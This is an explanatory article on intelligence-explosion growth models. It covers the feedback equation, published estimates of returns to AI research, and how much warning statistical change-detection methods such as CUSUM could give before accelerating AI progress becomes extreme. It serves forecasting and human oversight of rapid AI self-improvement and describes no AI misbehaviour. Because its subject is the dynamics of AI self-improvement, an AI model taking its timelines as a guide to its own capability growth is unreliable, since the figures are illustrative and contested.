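# How much warning an accelerating AI feedback loop would give before its extreme

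## The feedback loop, the blow-up and what counts as warning time

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

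Economists and mathematicians have since turned the argument into growth models. In the simplest models, progress speeds up until capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called the blow-up. No real system would get that far, but a real acceleration could follow the curve for some distance, and governments and companies would want to know early if that were happening. How early they could know depends on how sharply growth accelerates and how well anyone can detect the acceleration in noisy data.

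### From Good's machine to the software loop

Good overstated his case with "unquestionably." Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion may not follow even when machines do all the design work, because ideas get harder to find or because the loop runs short of another input, such as computing power or data. Feedback loops are common in technology. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design tools, yet sustaining chip progress has taken more and more researchers.

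AI may differ in how much of the work passes through the feedback loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect figures from the companies. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every human workday. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that such counts record activity and do not measure how much research labour that activity amounts to.

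Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. On their calibration, the loop sustains its own acceleration once a one-point rise on that scale makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. This rough estimate places the loop below the threshold as of September 2026.

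*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes feedback loops beyond software, in which AI designs better chips or runs the factories that make them. Each cycle of those loops takes many months or years, because someone has to refit or build a factory. The main delay in the software loop is training a new model, which takes about three months, so that loop would give the least warning.

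### The basic equation

The usual model of the software loop comes from the economics of innovation. Write A for the quality of AI software and E for the research labour at work on it. The rate of progress is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ gives the return on extra labour. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; below 1, it less than doubles it, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If a field stopped hiring and β were close to 1, each doubling of software quality would roughly halve the growth rate.

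Full automation changes this because E is then no longer fixed. Suppose software gains cut the computing power needed to run a model. A company can then run proportionally more automated researchers on the same chips, and E = kA for some constant k. Suppose instead that the gains make each model more capable. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the extra capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they concede is questionable. Either way, substitution gives

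dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

The growth rate is now c · A^ε, and everything turns on the sign of ε, the acceleration exponent. Many authors use the ratio r = λ/β instead and call it the returns to research effort. The two carry the same message, since ε = β(r − 1): r above 1 means ε above 0. The ratio has a handy reading in historical data, as the number of times software quality has doubled for each doubling of research effort. (Notation varies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes r for what is here 1 + ε. Both versions of r cross the threshold at 1, but their values differ elsewhere.)

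Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39 and r = 1.39. With these values, a doubling of software quality doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2.01. Growth is therefore 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

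Each case in the table below starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The equation then determines how each case develops.

| ε | r (at β = 1.01) | First five doublings, in months | Time for all five | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | 0.61 | 4.5, 5.9, 7.7, 10.1, 13.3 | 41.5 months | infinite |
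| 0 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22.5 months | infinite |
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 14.1 months | 19.0 months |

When ε is below zero, software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. At exactly zero, growth is exponential: the percentage rate is constant and so is the doubling time. Above zero, growth is super-exponential, so the percentage rate keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the last. In this equation the shrinking doubling times also add up to a finite total, which causes the blow-up. Such growth is hyperbolic, because A rises as a power of one over the time remaining. When ε = 1, each doubling halves the time to the next, as in an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, doublings of computing speed take two years, then one year, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord also shows that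 other equations give super-exponential growth without a blow-up.

The value 0.39 is uncertain. Two of the three subfield estimates of r have 90% credible intervals that reach below 1, one of them as low as 0.38. The value of λ is also suspiciously high. In the economist Charles Jones's original model, λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Computing power grew quickly over the years that the estimates cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent return to research may be a return to computing power, which would bias r upward. Their equation also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from several fields of machine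 learning that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimated a roughly even chance that a fully automated software loop would accelerate. Acceleration is therefore a serious possibility under full automation, and the figures in months are illustrations of it.

The apparent shape of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved linearly in Elo rating and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, though both measures describe the same games. Likewise, a record can look super-exponential on one scale but not on the logarithm of that scale. A blow-up remains after taking the logarithm, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a given date, its logarithm does too.

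### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it blew up, or reached infinity, on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the world's population was still finite. The curve had nevertheless described a long stretch of history, which is all such a curve is expected to do. Exponential growth has the same limitation. Bacteria in a dish, for example, double at a constant rate only until they run short of food. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity, and treats the blow-up date as a sign that some unmodelled effect must take over before then.

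Chan and colleagues name two such effects: some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware can only run so fast. Forethought roughly estimates that software might become about a trillion times more efficient, which is 40 doublings, and that the pace of progress could in theory rise to about a hundred times its recent level. With ε = 0.39, the pace would reach that level after 17 doublings, so progress would reach this speed limit long before software ran out of room to improve. The minimum time needed to train and test a new model could limit the pace even earlier.

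Choosing a finite extreme avoids the problem. Chan and colleagues use the point at which progress runs at ten times its starting pace, so that a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. That requires 8.5 doublings and, on the central numbers, arrives after about 17 months. The blow-up would follow about two months later, so counting down to the tenfold pace instead of to infinity makes little difference to the warning time. The tenfold pace is also worth being warned of in itself. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the dangers of an explosion. A stated capability can serve equally well as the end point, for instance the first system that outperforms human experts in most fields. It has the advantage of being testable, though someone must first work out how many doublings away it is.

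### Onset, alarm and extreme

Warning time starts at onset, when the feedback loop begins to raise the growth rate. Onset may not coincide with anything a company would announce. For example, AI could write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up progress if computing power for experiments were the constraint. When AI first takes over a set of tasks, progress jumps, but Forethought observes that it may then slow again if the loop is too weak. Treating such a jump as onset would be a false alarm, because no lasting acceleration would be under way.

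Detection delay is the time from onset until the data justify an alarm at a stated error rate. The definition includes an error rate because an observer who always raises the alarm would have no delay, but the alarm would not be credible. Li and colleagues allow a 5% chance of an alarm under steady growth and a 5% chance of no alarm under acceleration. Warning time runs from the justified alarm to the blow-up, or to whichever finite extreme the observer has chosen. The delay and the warning time add up to the duration of the acceleration, so even a long acceleration can give little warning if the delay takes up most of it.

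Li and colleagues calculate the warning time for a case in which capability rises through many small discoveries, each worth 1%, and the observer knows the starting pace and the size of the acceleration to look for. The alarm comes on average 6.6 months after onset, and the blow-up comes ten months after that. (The whole acceleration lasts just under 17 months here, rather than the 19 in the table, because they match the initial growth rate to a 4.5-month doubling time and let the first doubling come slightly sooner.) The warning before the pace has risen tenfold is a little over eight months. Detection is harder in practice because observers do not know when onset was and check the data repeatedly, which creates more chances for a false alarm. Li and colleagues leave both problems unsolved. Outsiders also get information late, because companies use new systems internally before anyone else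 sees them.

Whether eight or ten months is enough depends on a fourth quantity, the time a response needs. Passing a law or building the means to verify an agreement can take years, while a company can halt a training run in a day. For a slow response, even an immediate alarm may come too late. Li and colleagues also consider progress that comes in large steps, each doubling capability after a random wait. If the first step is expected after 4.5 months, the blow-up arrives within a year of onset in 14% of cases, so a twelve-month response started on the day of onset would be too late about one time in seven. To have a 95% chance of being in place before the blow-up, the response would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months, but in this example it is already down to 4.5 months at onset.

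An alarm also needs a signal to detect, and the obvious candidate is the growth rate. If the loop is accelerating, doubling times shrink, and a careful observer may be able to tell the shrinkage from chance. Research on tipping points, thresholds past which a system leaves its present state and does not return by itself, suggests another signal. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they approach such a threshold, so their response to disturbances can change while the average trend still looks steady. Whether an AI research loop would behave this way is an open question. There may also be no precursor at all, if a single discovery carries capability most of the way to the extreme in one step.

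## Shrinking doubling times and the time they leave

In the basic equation, the strength of the loop and the current doubling time determine how much time remains before the blow-up. For example, in the four-year case that Ord takes from Solomonoff, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Two years remain when the two-year doubling ends, and one year remains when the one-year doubling ends. The time left always equals the length of the doubling that has just finished, so an observer who knew the pattern could work out the date of the blow-up from the latest measurement alone.

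Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a less tidy model. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the rate of halving would rise in proportion to the combined number of human and artificial computer scientists. A fixed yearly budget pays for the artificial ones. If one year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the combined community in the model becomes infinitely large after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Late in the process, each halving of the cost takes about 71% as long as the one before. In Ord's version it takes 50% as long, because every researcher speeds up as soon as the chips do, whereas in Solomonoff's model it takes time to buy a larger workforce.

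Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and for the eleven-year case he limited his claim to growth by a factor of at least 100. His equations reach that factor only about six weeks before the infinity, although the community's first doubling takes more than five years. Growth in the basic equation of the software loop is similarly concentrated near the end.

### Solving the equation

In that equation the growth rate is g = c · A^ε. When A grows at the rate g, A^ε grows at the rate ε · g, and so does g itself:

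dg/dt = ε · g²

The reciprocal of the growth rate is simpler to follow. Its rate of change is −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −ε, a constant. So 1/g falls in a straight line from its starting value 1/g0 and reaches zero at the time T* = 1/(ε · g0). Zero for 1/g means infinity for g, so T* is the blow-up date. Turning the straight line back into a growth rate gives

g(t) = g0 / (1 − t/T*)

and the time left at any moment is

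T* − t = 1/(ε · g)

Under the formula, the time left depends only on ε and the current growth rate g, not on how long the loop took to reach that rate. The doubling time at the current pace is 0.69/g, and the time left equals 1.44/ε such doubling times, or 3.7 when ε = 0.39. The current doubling time also falls linearly, by about eight days every month at ε = 0.39.

As a rule of thumb, when growth runs at m times its starting rate, 1/m of the original time remains. Half the time has gone when the pace has doubled, and nine tenths when it has risen tenfold. An observer who knows when the acceleration began can estimate the time left without knowing ε. If the loop started t months ago and progress now runs at m times its old pace, t/(m − 1) months remain. For example, if the pace has doubled in ten months, another ten months remain.

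The same expression shows why early estimates are fragile. Suppose that six months after onset the measured pace is up by 20%. The rule gives 30 months to the blow-up. If the true increase is 40%, only 15 months remain, and a measurement of AI progress could easily be wrong by that much. Later on, the same error matters less. (The rule also treats progress as smooth; if improvements come at random moments, the date itself is uncertain even for an observer with perfect measurements.)

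People more often see completed doublings than instantaneous growth rates. Integrating the equation from A to 2A gives the length of one doubling as (1 − 2^(−ε)) / (ε · g), where g is the growth rate at its start. By the end of the doubling, g has risen by a factor of 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long. The lengths form a geometric series, so if the first doubling takes d months, all of them together take d / (1 − 2^(−ε)) months. Each doubling therefore uses up the same share of the time left when it begins. That share is half in Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, where ε = 1, and 24% when ε = 0.39.

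### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use the series to reach their figure of 17 months for a tenfold pace. The increase takes 8.5 doublings, and to avoid the fraction they add up nine, of which the first lasts 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By the rule above, the tenfold pace comes after 17.1 months, which is nine tenths of the 19 months to the blow-up. That leaves 1.9 months.

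Most of the progress comes late in those months. The pace takes 9.5 months to double, and by then software is about six times as good as at the start. Over the next 7.6 months, software improves about another sixtyfold and the pace reaches ten times its starting level. Someone judging by what AI can do would find the first half of the acceleration unremarkable.

The same arithmetic also shows how late a response can start. The time from an m-fold pace to the tenfold pace is T* · (1/m − 1/10). To be ready by the tenfold pace, a measure that takes six months to put in place has to start before the pace reaches 2.4-fold. A fivefold pace would be very strong evidence, but an observer who waits for it has 1.9 months before the tenfold pace and 3.8 months before the blow-up.

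Li and colleagues get a blow-up after 16.65 months because they treat the 4.5 months as the doubling time at the starting pace, not as the length of the first doubling. The pace then rises, so the first doubling takes 3.94 months. For the first doubling to take 4.5 months, the starting pace must be slower, such that software would double in 5.1 months if the pace stayed constant.

The 4.5-month estimate comes from a steady trend that researchers fitted, and under steady growth the two meanings of "doubling time" coincide. If that trend is the pace when the loop takes over, 16.65 months is the better answer. The two answers differ by about half the length of the first doubling, whether the loop is weak or strong. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about r, but it is longer than the time between the tenfold pace and the blow-up, so anyone giving a countdown has to state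 which meaning they are using.

### How the time depends on the strength of the loop

The values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues average come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The table shows what those values and their average imply if β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The first and last rows use the ends of the 90% credible interval for language models, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model and its assumptions hold.

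| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings before the tenfold pace | Months to a doubled pace | Months to a tenfold pace | Months to the blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 95% | 48 | 48 | 86 | 95 |
| 1.2 | 87% | 16 | 17 | 31 | 34 |
| 1.39 | 76% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17 | 19 |
| 1.9 | 53% | 3.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 3.21 | 21% | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Of the three fields, only language models have an interval entirely above 1, and even there the blow-up could be anywhere from less than six months to almost eight years away. The other two intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which no blow-up occurs.

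A weaker loop leaves more time but is harder to notice. At r = 1.2 the second doubling takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5. That 18-day difference could easily be noise, but 26 months remain when the second doubling ends. At r = 1.9 the second doubling takes 2.4 months, an obvious change, but only 2.7 months remain when it ends. A strong loop also gives an observer very few doublings to compare before progress becomes extreme. The weaker loop probably still gives more warning because, under the idealised conditions that Li and colleagues study, the number of observations needed to detect a loop grows more slowly than the time available as the loop weakens.

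Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their own inputs. They had only an average growth rate for software in each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Paper counts also miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. As a check, they replaced the paper counts with OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. This put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, under which the feedback fades. Including academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, would raise r again.

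A more serious objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and a software loop on a fixed stock of chips multiplies only the researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input at a leading laboratory. If extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments, the loop has only a third of its strength, and all their central estimates of r fall below 1, to between 0.4 and 0.63. If labour cannot make up for them at all, research can grow no faster than computing power, and no value of r produces an explosion.

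Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also accounts for fixed hardware and still arrives at a median r of 1.2. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and roughly triples it, because better training also makes each AI researcher more capable and because the figure omits improvements made after initial training. It then subtracts only a quarter for the shortage of experiments. It argues that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number researchers can run has never risen much. Further deductions, for algorithms that work only on ever larger hardware and for returns that worsen over time, bring the figure down to 1.2.

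The disagreement over whether there is any countdown is largely about how much past progress depended on growing computing power. To settle this, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves its software. Until someone runs this experiment, the table's rows depend on a feedback loop that may not exist in that form.

### Durations when the loop starts with a jump

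Chan and colleagues assume a starting pace close to today's. Forethought expects the pace to jump at full automation, which it defines as the point when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Using surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, it estimates that software progress would become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. By its measure, the median speed-up would cut software's doubling time from three months to 11 days.

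A jump of this kind shortens everything that follows in proportion. An eightfold jump at the start of Chan and colleagues' example would cut its 19 months to 2.4. Forethought's own median case accelerates much less because it pairs r = 1.2 with β = 0.25 instead of 1.01. Since ε = β(r − 1), ε is only 0.05. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how fast it accelerates also depends on β. At ε = 0.05, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the remaining-time formula gives about eleven months from the jump to the blow-up.

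In Forethought's model, doubling times stop shrinking well before software hits its limits. The model lowers r a little with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at those limits. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and the acceleration ends a sixth of the way there, when r falls to 1. Nearly all of the extra speed in this case comes from the initial jump. Someone watching for shrinking doubling times would see one abrupt change, which leaves progress running at eight times its former pace, and then almost no further change.

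To allow for uncertainty, Forethought ran many simulations with different values for the jump, the returns and the limits. It measures results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. It attributes half of that progress to computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
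|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers, and the limits of software are largely guesswork, but the comparison with Chan and colleagues is still informative. In their example, the twelve months before the pace reaches tenfold contain a little over seven doublings. That is 2.8 years of software progress at the old rate, but only 1.4 years by Forethought's measure. Reaching a tenfold pace by the end of a year is therefore much milder than making ten years of progress within that year.

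Forethought estimates a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario of *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software loop would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. With ε = 0.39 and no jump, a loop that stopped at that tenfold improvement would run for about 11 months and raise the pace of progress 2.5-fold, well short of the tenfold speedup mark.

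Two variants of Forethought's model bear on how suddenly the acceleration would start. In one, developers have to give up some of each software gain to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. The pace then doubles after about six doublings of software instead of five, and the probabilities hardly change. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, with a boost that begins at 10% and climbs over five years to the level the main version reaches at once. With a median boost of eight, the pace of software progress doubles within the first year, so observers would see a marked acceleration well before AI had taken over all of the research.

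## When acceleration can be told from a steady trend

An observer who sees two short doublings in a row cannot yet tell acceleration from luck, because discoveries arrive at irregular intervals even when the average pace is constant. Li and colleagues calculated how long a record must be before luck becomes an implausible explanation. They assumed a nearly ideal observer, who has a complete record, knows the old pace exactly, and has a precise description of the acceleration to look for. Each of these advantages that a real observer lacks shortens the warning.

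### One decision on a perfect record

Progress in the model consists of separate ideas, each of which raises capability by the same percentage. The observer sees every idea and notes when it arrives. If growth is steady, ideas arrive at a constant average rate, q0. If the feedback loop is at work, each idea multiplies the rate by e^ℓ, where

ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h)

and h is the idea size: 0.01 for ideas worth 1%, and 1 for ideas that double capability. The waits between ideas are random in both cases, like the waits between clicks of a Geiger counter. After n ideas the observer decides once, either for steady growth or for acceleration. Li and colleagues look for n*, the smallest n that meets their 5% limits on false alarms and missed accelerations.

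The best rule for such a decision uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under acceleration divided by its probability under steady growth. No other rule misses fewer accelerations at the same rate of false alarms. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each wait. A wait of length τ that follows k earlier ideas contributes

kℓ − (e^(kℓ) − 1) · q0 · τ

A positive total favours acceleration and a negative one favours steady growth.

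If each idea doubles capability and ε = 0.39, then ℓ is 0.27. Under steady growth, a doubling takes 4.5 months on average. After four ideas, an accelerating loop would have cut the average wait to 1.5 months. If the next idea takes 1.5 months, its term is 0.43, so such a wait is about 1.5 times as likely under acceleration as under steady growth. If it takes 4.5 months, the term is −0.87, and the wait is 2.4 times as likely under steady growth. A single short wait is weak evidence of acceleration, since even an instant arrival would be only about three times as likely under acceleration. The evidence against acceleration grows without limit as the wait gets longer.

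### The cube-root law

Early waits carry almost no evidence, because the loop has barely changed the pace by then. When the acceleration is real, the wait after k ideas adds (kℓ)²/2 to the logarithm on average, as long as kℓ is small. The sum of k² over n ideas is about n³/3, so the evidence builds up as

ℓ²n³/6

Doubling the length of the record therefore gives eight times as much evidence of acceleration. If the pace had instead jumped once and stayed at its new level, doubling the record would only double the evidence.

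Whether this much evidence is enough depends on how widely chance scatters the total. Its variance is about ℓ²n³/3. Under steady growth the total has the same average size with a minus sign, so a threshold at zero lies halfway between the two averages. For errors of 5% on either side, each average must lie at least 1.645 standard deviations from the threshold. Writing z for that number gives ℓ²n³/12 = z², and so

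n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

At 5% error this is 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3). Li and colleagues proved that the law becomes exact as ℓ approaches zero, and it also works well for larger ℓ. It gives 129 for 1% ideas, where the exact answer is 130, and 8 for doublings, where the exact answer is 9.

Under this law, cutting both error rates from 5% to 1% takes only 26% more ideas. With 1% ideas, that moves the decision from 6.6 months after onset to about 7.8. If ε falls by half, the observer needs 1.59 times as many ideas, but the whole acceleration lasts twice as long, so more warning remains.

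### Idea size decides how much warning is left

Li and colleagues calculated exact results for four idea sizes, with ε = 0.39 and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The last column of the table follows from the number of ideas and ℓ.

| Idea size | Ideas needed | Months from onset to decision | Months left, on average | Range of months left (5% to 95%) | Pace at decision, relative to start |
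|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 | 3 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 89 times |

If each idea doubles capability, the test can tell acceleration from a steady trend only after progress has passed ten times its starting pace. An observer who had chosen that pace as the extreme would get no warning. If each idea multiplies capability by ten, the test can tell them apart about a quarter of a month before the blow-up, when capability has already grown 100,000-fold. Growth that large would be obvious without a statistical test, although a few lucky discoveries in a row could still explain it.

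Larger ideas leave less time because each uses a larger share of it. A 1% idea uses 0.4% of the expected time left, a doubling uses 24%, and a tenfold idea uses 59%. Fewer ideas are needed as they get larger, but the number doesn't fall fast enough to compensate. The share of the original time left at the decision is roughly exp(−3.19 · ℓ^(1/3)), which is half when ideas are worth about 2.5% each.

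Knowing the size of real ideas in AI research would be useful, but Li and colleagues treat this size, h, as a free parameter with no direct counterpart in data, and counting research outputs does not measure it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later over a sign error. Li and colleagues use this release to show how far a manuscript is from an idea in their sense, which has to be valid and already in use in the next round of research. Observers also disagree about what the use of AI tools means. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, reports that some see in it the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to the change from machine code to modern programming languages.

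Observing progress infrequently delays the detection of acceleration much less than having progress arrive in large ideas. Suppose each idea improves capability by 1%, but an outsider learns only when capability has doubled. Each doubling takes seventy ideas, so their random waits largely cancel out, and under steady growth the length of a doubling varies by only about 12%. The loop would shorten the second doubling by a third, from 4.5 months to 3. By the author's calculation, the outsider could tell acceleration from steady growth after two doublings, about seven months after onset, with less than 5% error. If each doubling comes from a single discovery, its waiting time varies by 100%, and telling the two apart takes nine doublings. An annual or quarterly report could therefore miss little when progress comes in small steps, but even a perfect daily log would not help much when the steps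 are large.

### Unknown baseline and unknown strength

The 6.6-month figure is for an observer who knows q0, the old pace. An observer who doesn't know it can only compare the waits with one another. Li and colleagues do this by dividing each wait by the total length of the record, which removes q0 from the calculation. Because the pace may always have been fast, short waits are then evidence of acceleration only if earlier waits were longer.

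This step leaves about a quarter of the evidence. Because evidence grows with the cube of the record's length, the observer needs 4^(1/3), or 1.59, times as many ideas. Li and colleagues conjecture this factor but have not proved it. For 1% ideas, the decision would take about 206 ideas and 9.2 months, leaving 7.5 months of warning. For doublings, it would take about 14 ideas and leave roughly two weeks.

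A record that starts well before onset removes most of this disadvantage, because the observer can measure the old pace before it changes. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) demonstrates this in simulations of 100,000 random sequences per case. The average of the data shifted after either 25 or 100 observations, and the tests detected the later shifts with less delay. Observers who start monitoring only when they suspect an acceleration lose this advantage.

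No record of fixed length can guarantee a low error rate if the observer wants to detect any acceleration, however slight. A weak enough loop produces almost the same waits as steady growth, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss it nearly 95% of the time. The observer would often miss somewhat stronger loops too. If an observer uses 130 ideas to look for a loop with ε = 0.39, the approximation behind the cube-root law implies that they would miss a loop of half that strength (r of about 1.2) half the time, and one of a quarter of that strength about 79% of the time.

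The observer therefore has to choose the weakest loop worth an alarm and collect enough data to detect it. Under the law, detecting the half-strength loop takes about 206 ideas, which arrive over 11 months. That would leave 22 months, so the longer delay is acceptable. A loop too weak to detect for years also takes years to become dangerous, if its strength stays the same. If the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research, the early data will understate how much growth will later accelerate.

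### Unknown onset and repeated checks

In practice, someone monitoring for acceleration does not know when it will start and has to keep testing, and the 5% error rates of Li and colleagues do not apply to repeated tests. Someone who ran a fresh 5% test on each year's data would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years of steady growth. Testing after every idea would raise even more false alarms.

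Statisticians have studied this situation since factories began to monitor the quality of their output. The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. In its basic form it looks for a sudden change from one known pattern to another. The observer computes the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation and adds it to a running total, but never lets the total fall below zero:

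W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + log-likelihood ratio of observation n)

The terms are negative on average before the change, so W stays close to zero, and positive on average afterward, so W climbs. The observer raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Resetting W to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a large negative total that later evidence would have to offset. It also spares the observer from having to guess the date of onset.

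A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay before detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a shift too small to see by eye. A threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 produced a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky, since a standard approximation puts the average delay at that threshold above 200.

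Continuous monitoring will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually, so the probability of one has little meaning. The usual measure is the average time until the first false alarm when nothing changes. If the observer sets b = ln(N), that average is at least N observations. The average delay after a real change is then about ln(N)/D, where D is the average evidence in each observation after the change. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, he was the first to frame the problem as minimising the worst-case average delay at a given false-alarm rate. In 1971 he proved that CUSUM comes close to this minimum when false alarms are rare.

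The basic form does not fit an accelerating loop, because the pace keeps changing after onset and D is not constant. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends CUSUM to changes that grow or fade. The observer considers every possible onset date within a recent window, adds up the evidence for each, and keeps the largest total. The threshold ln(N) still guarantees an average of at least N observations before a false alarm. The average delay is roughly the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach ln(N), and no other method can have a shorter one when false alarms are very rare.

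Combining this result with the evidence formula of Li and colleagues gives a delay for the AI loop. Setting ℓ²n³/6 equal to ln(N) yields

n ≈ (6 · ln N)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

which has the same power of ℓ as the cube-root law. The author's own estimates in the table use the exact evidence in each wait instead of the approximation. They assume 1% ideas, ε = 0.39, and an observer who knows the baseline and the strength but not the onset.

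| Average time to a false alarm under steady growth | Average delay after onset | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 10 years | 7.4 months | 9.3 months |
| 100 years | 7.9 months | 8.8 months |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer delays the alarm by little more than a month. If the pace made a single jump instead, the delay would be proportional to ln(N) and would nearly double. These are averages, and the alarm will often come later. To catch 19 out of 20 accelerations in time, an observer who accepts one false alarm every ten years should allow almost nine months. Not knowing when the acceleration began is therefore a modest handicap when ideas are small. When each idea is a doubling, the same false-alarm rate gives a delay of about 17 months and leaves about two months of warning, so large ideas remain the greater obstacle.

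Liang and colleagues also cover the case where the strength is unknown. Their observer tries every strength within a set range with every onset date and keeps the best-fitting combination. The extra freedom requires a slightly higher threshold. In their simulations, the delay was close to that of an observer who knew the strength in advance. However, the range has to be limited, and their theory assumes independent observations and a well-measured baseline.

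They tried the method on the spread of COVID-19 in three American areas: Wayne County in Michigan, New York City, and Hamilton County in Ohio. They fitted the baseline to 20 days of low and stable case numbers and started monitoring on 15 June 2021, with the threshold set for an average of 1,000 days between false alarms. The total stayed near zero for weeks and then rose sharply past the threshold around late July in all three places, while the daily counts fluctuated widely. An epidemic wave resembles a feedback loop in that infections cause more infections. But health departments publish daily case counts for whole populations, and nobody has a comparable count of research progress in AI.

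A test that looks for a sudden step would detect a gradual acceleration late. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) tested methods on data that drifted slowly from one level to another. Ordinary change-point methods detected a single change and placed it near the middle of the drift. They also took considerably longer to detect it than a model designed for gradual change needed to detect the onset. This error would matter for AI because any estimate of the time left depends on when the loop began.

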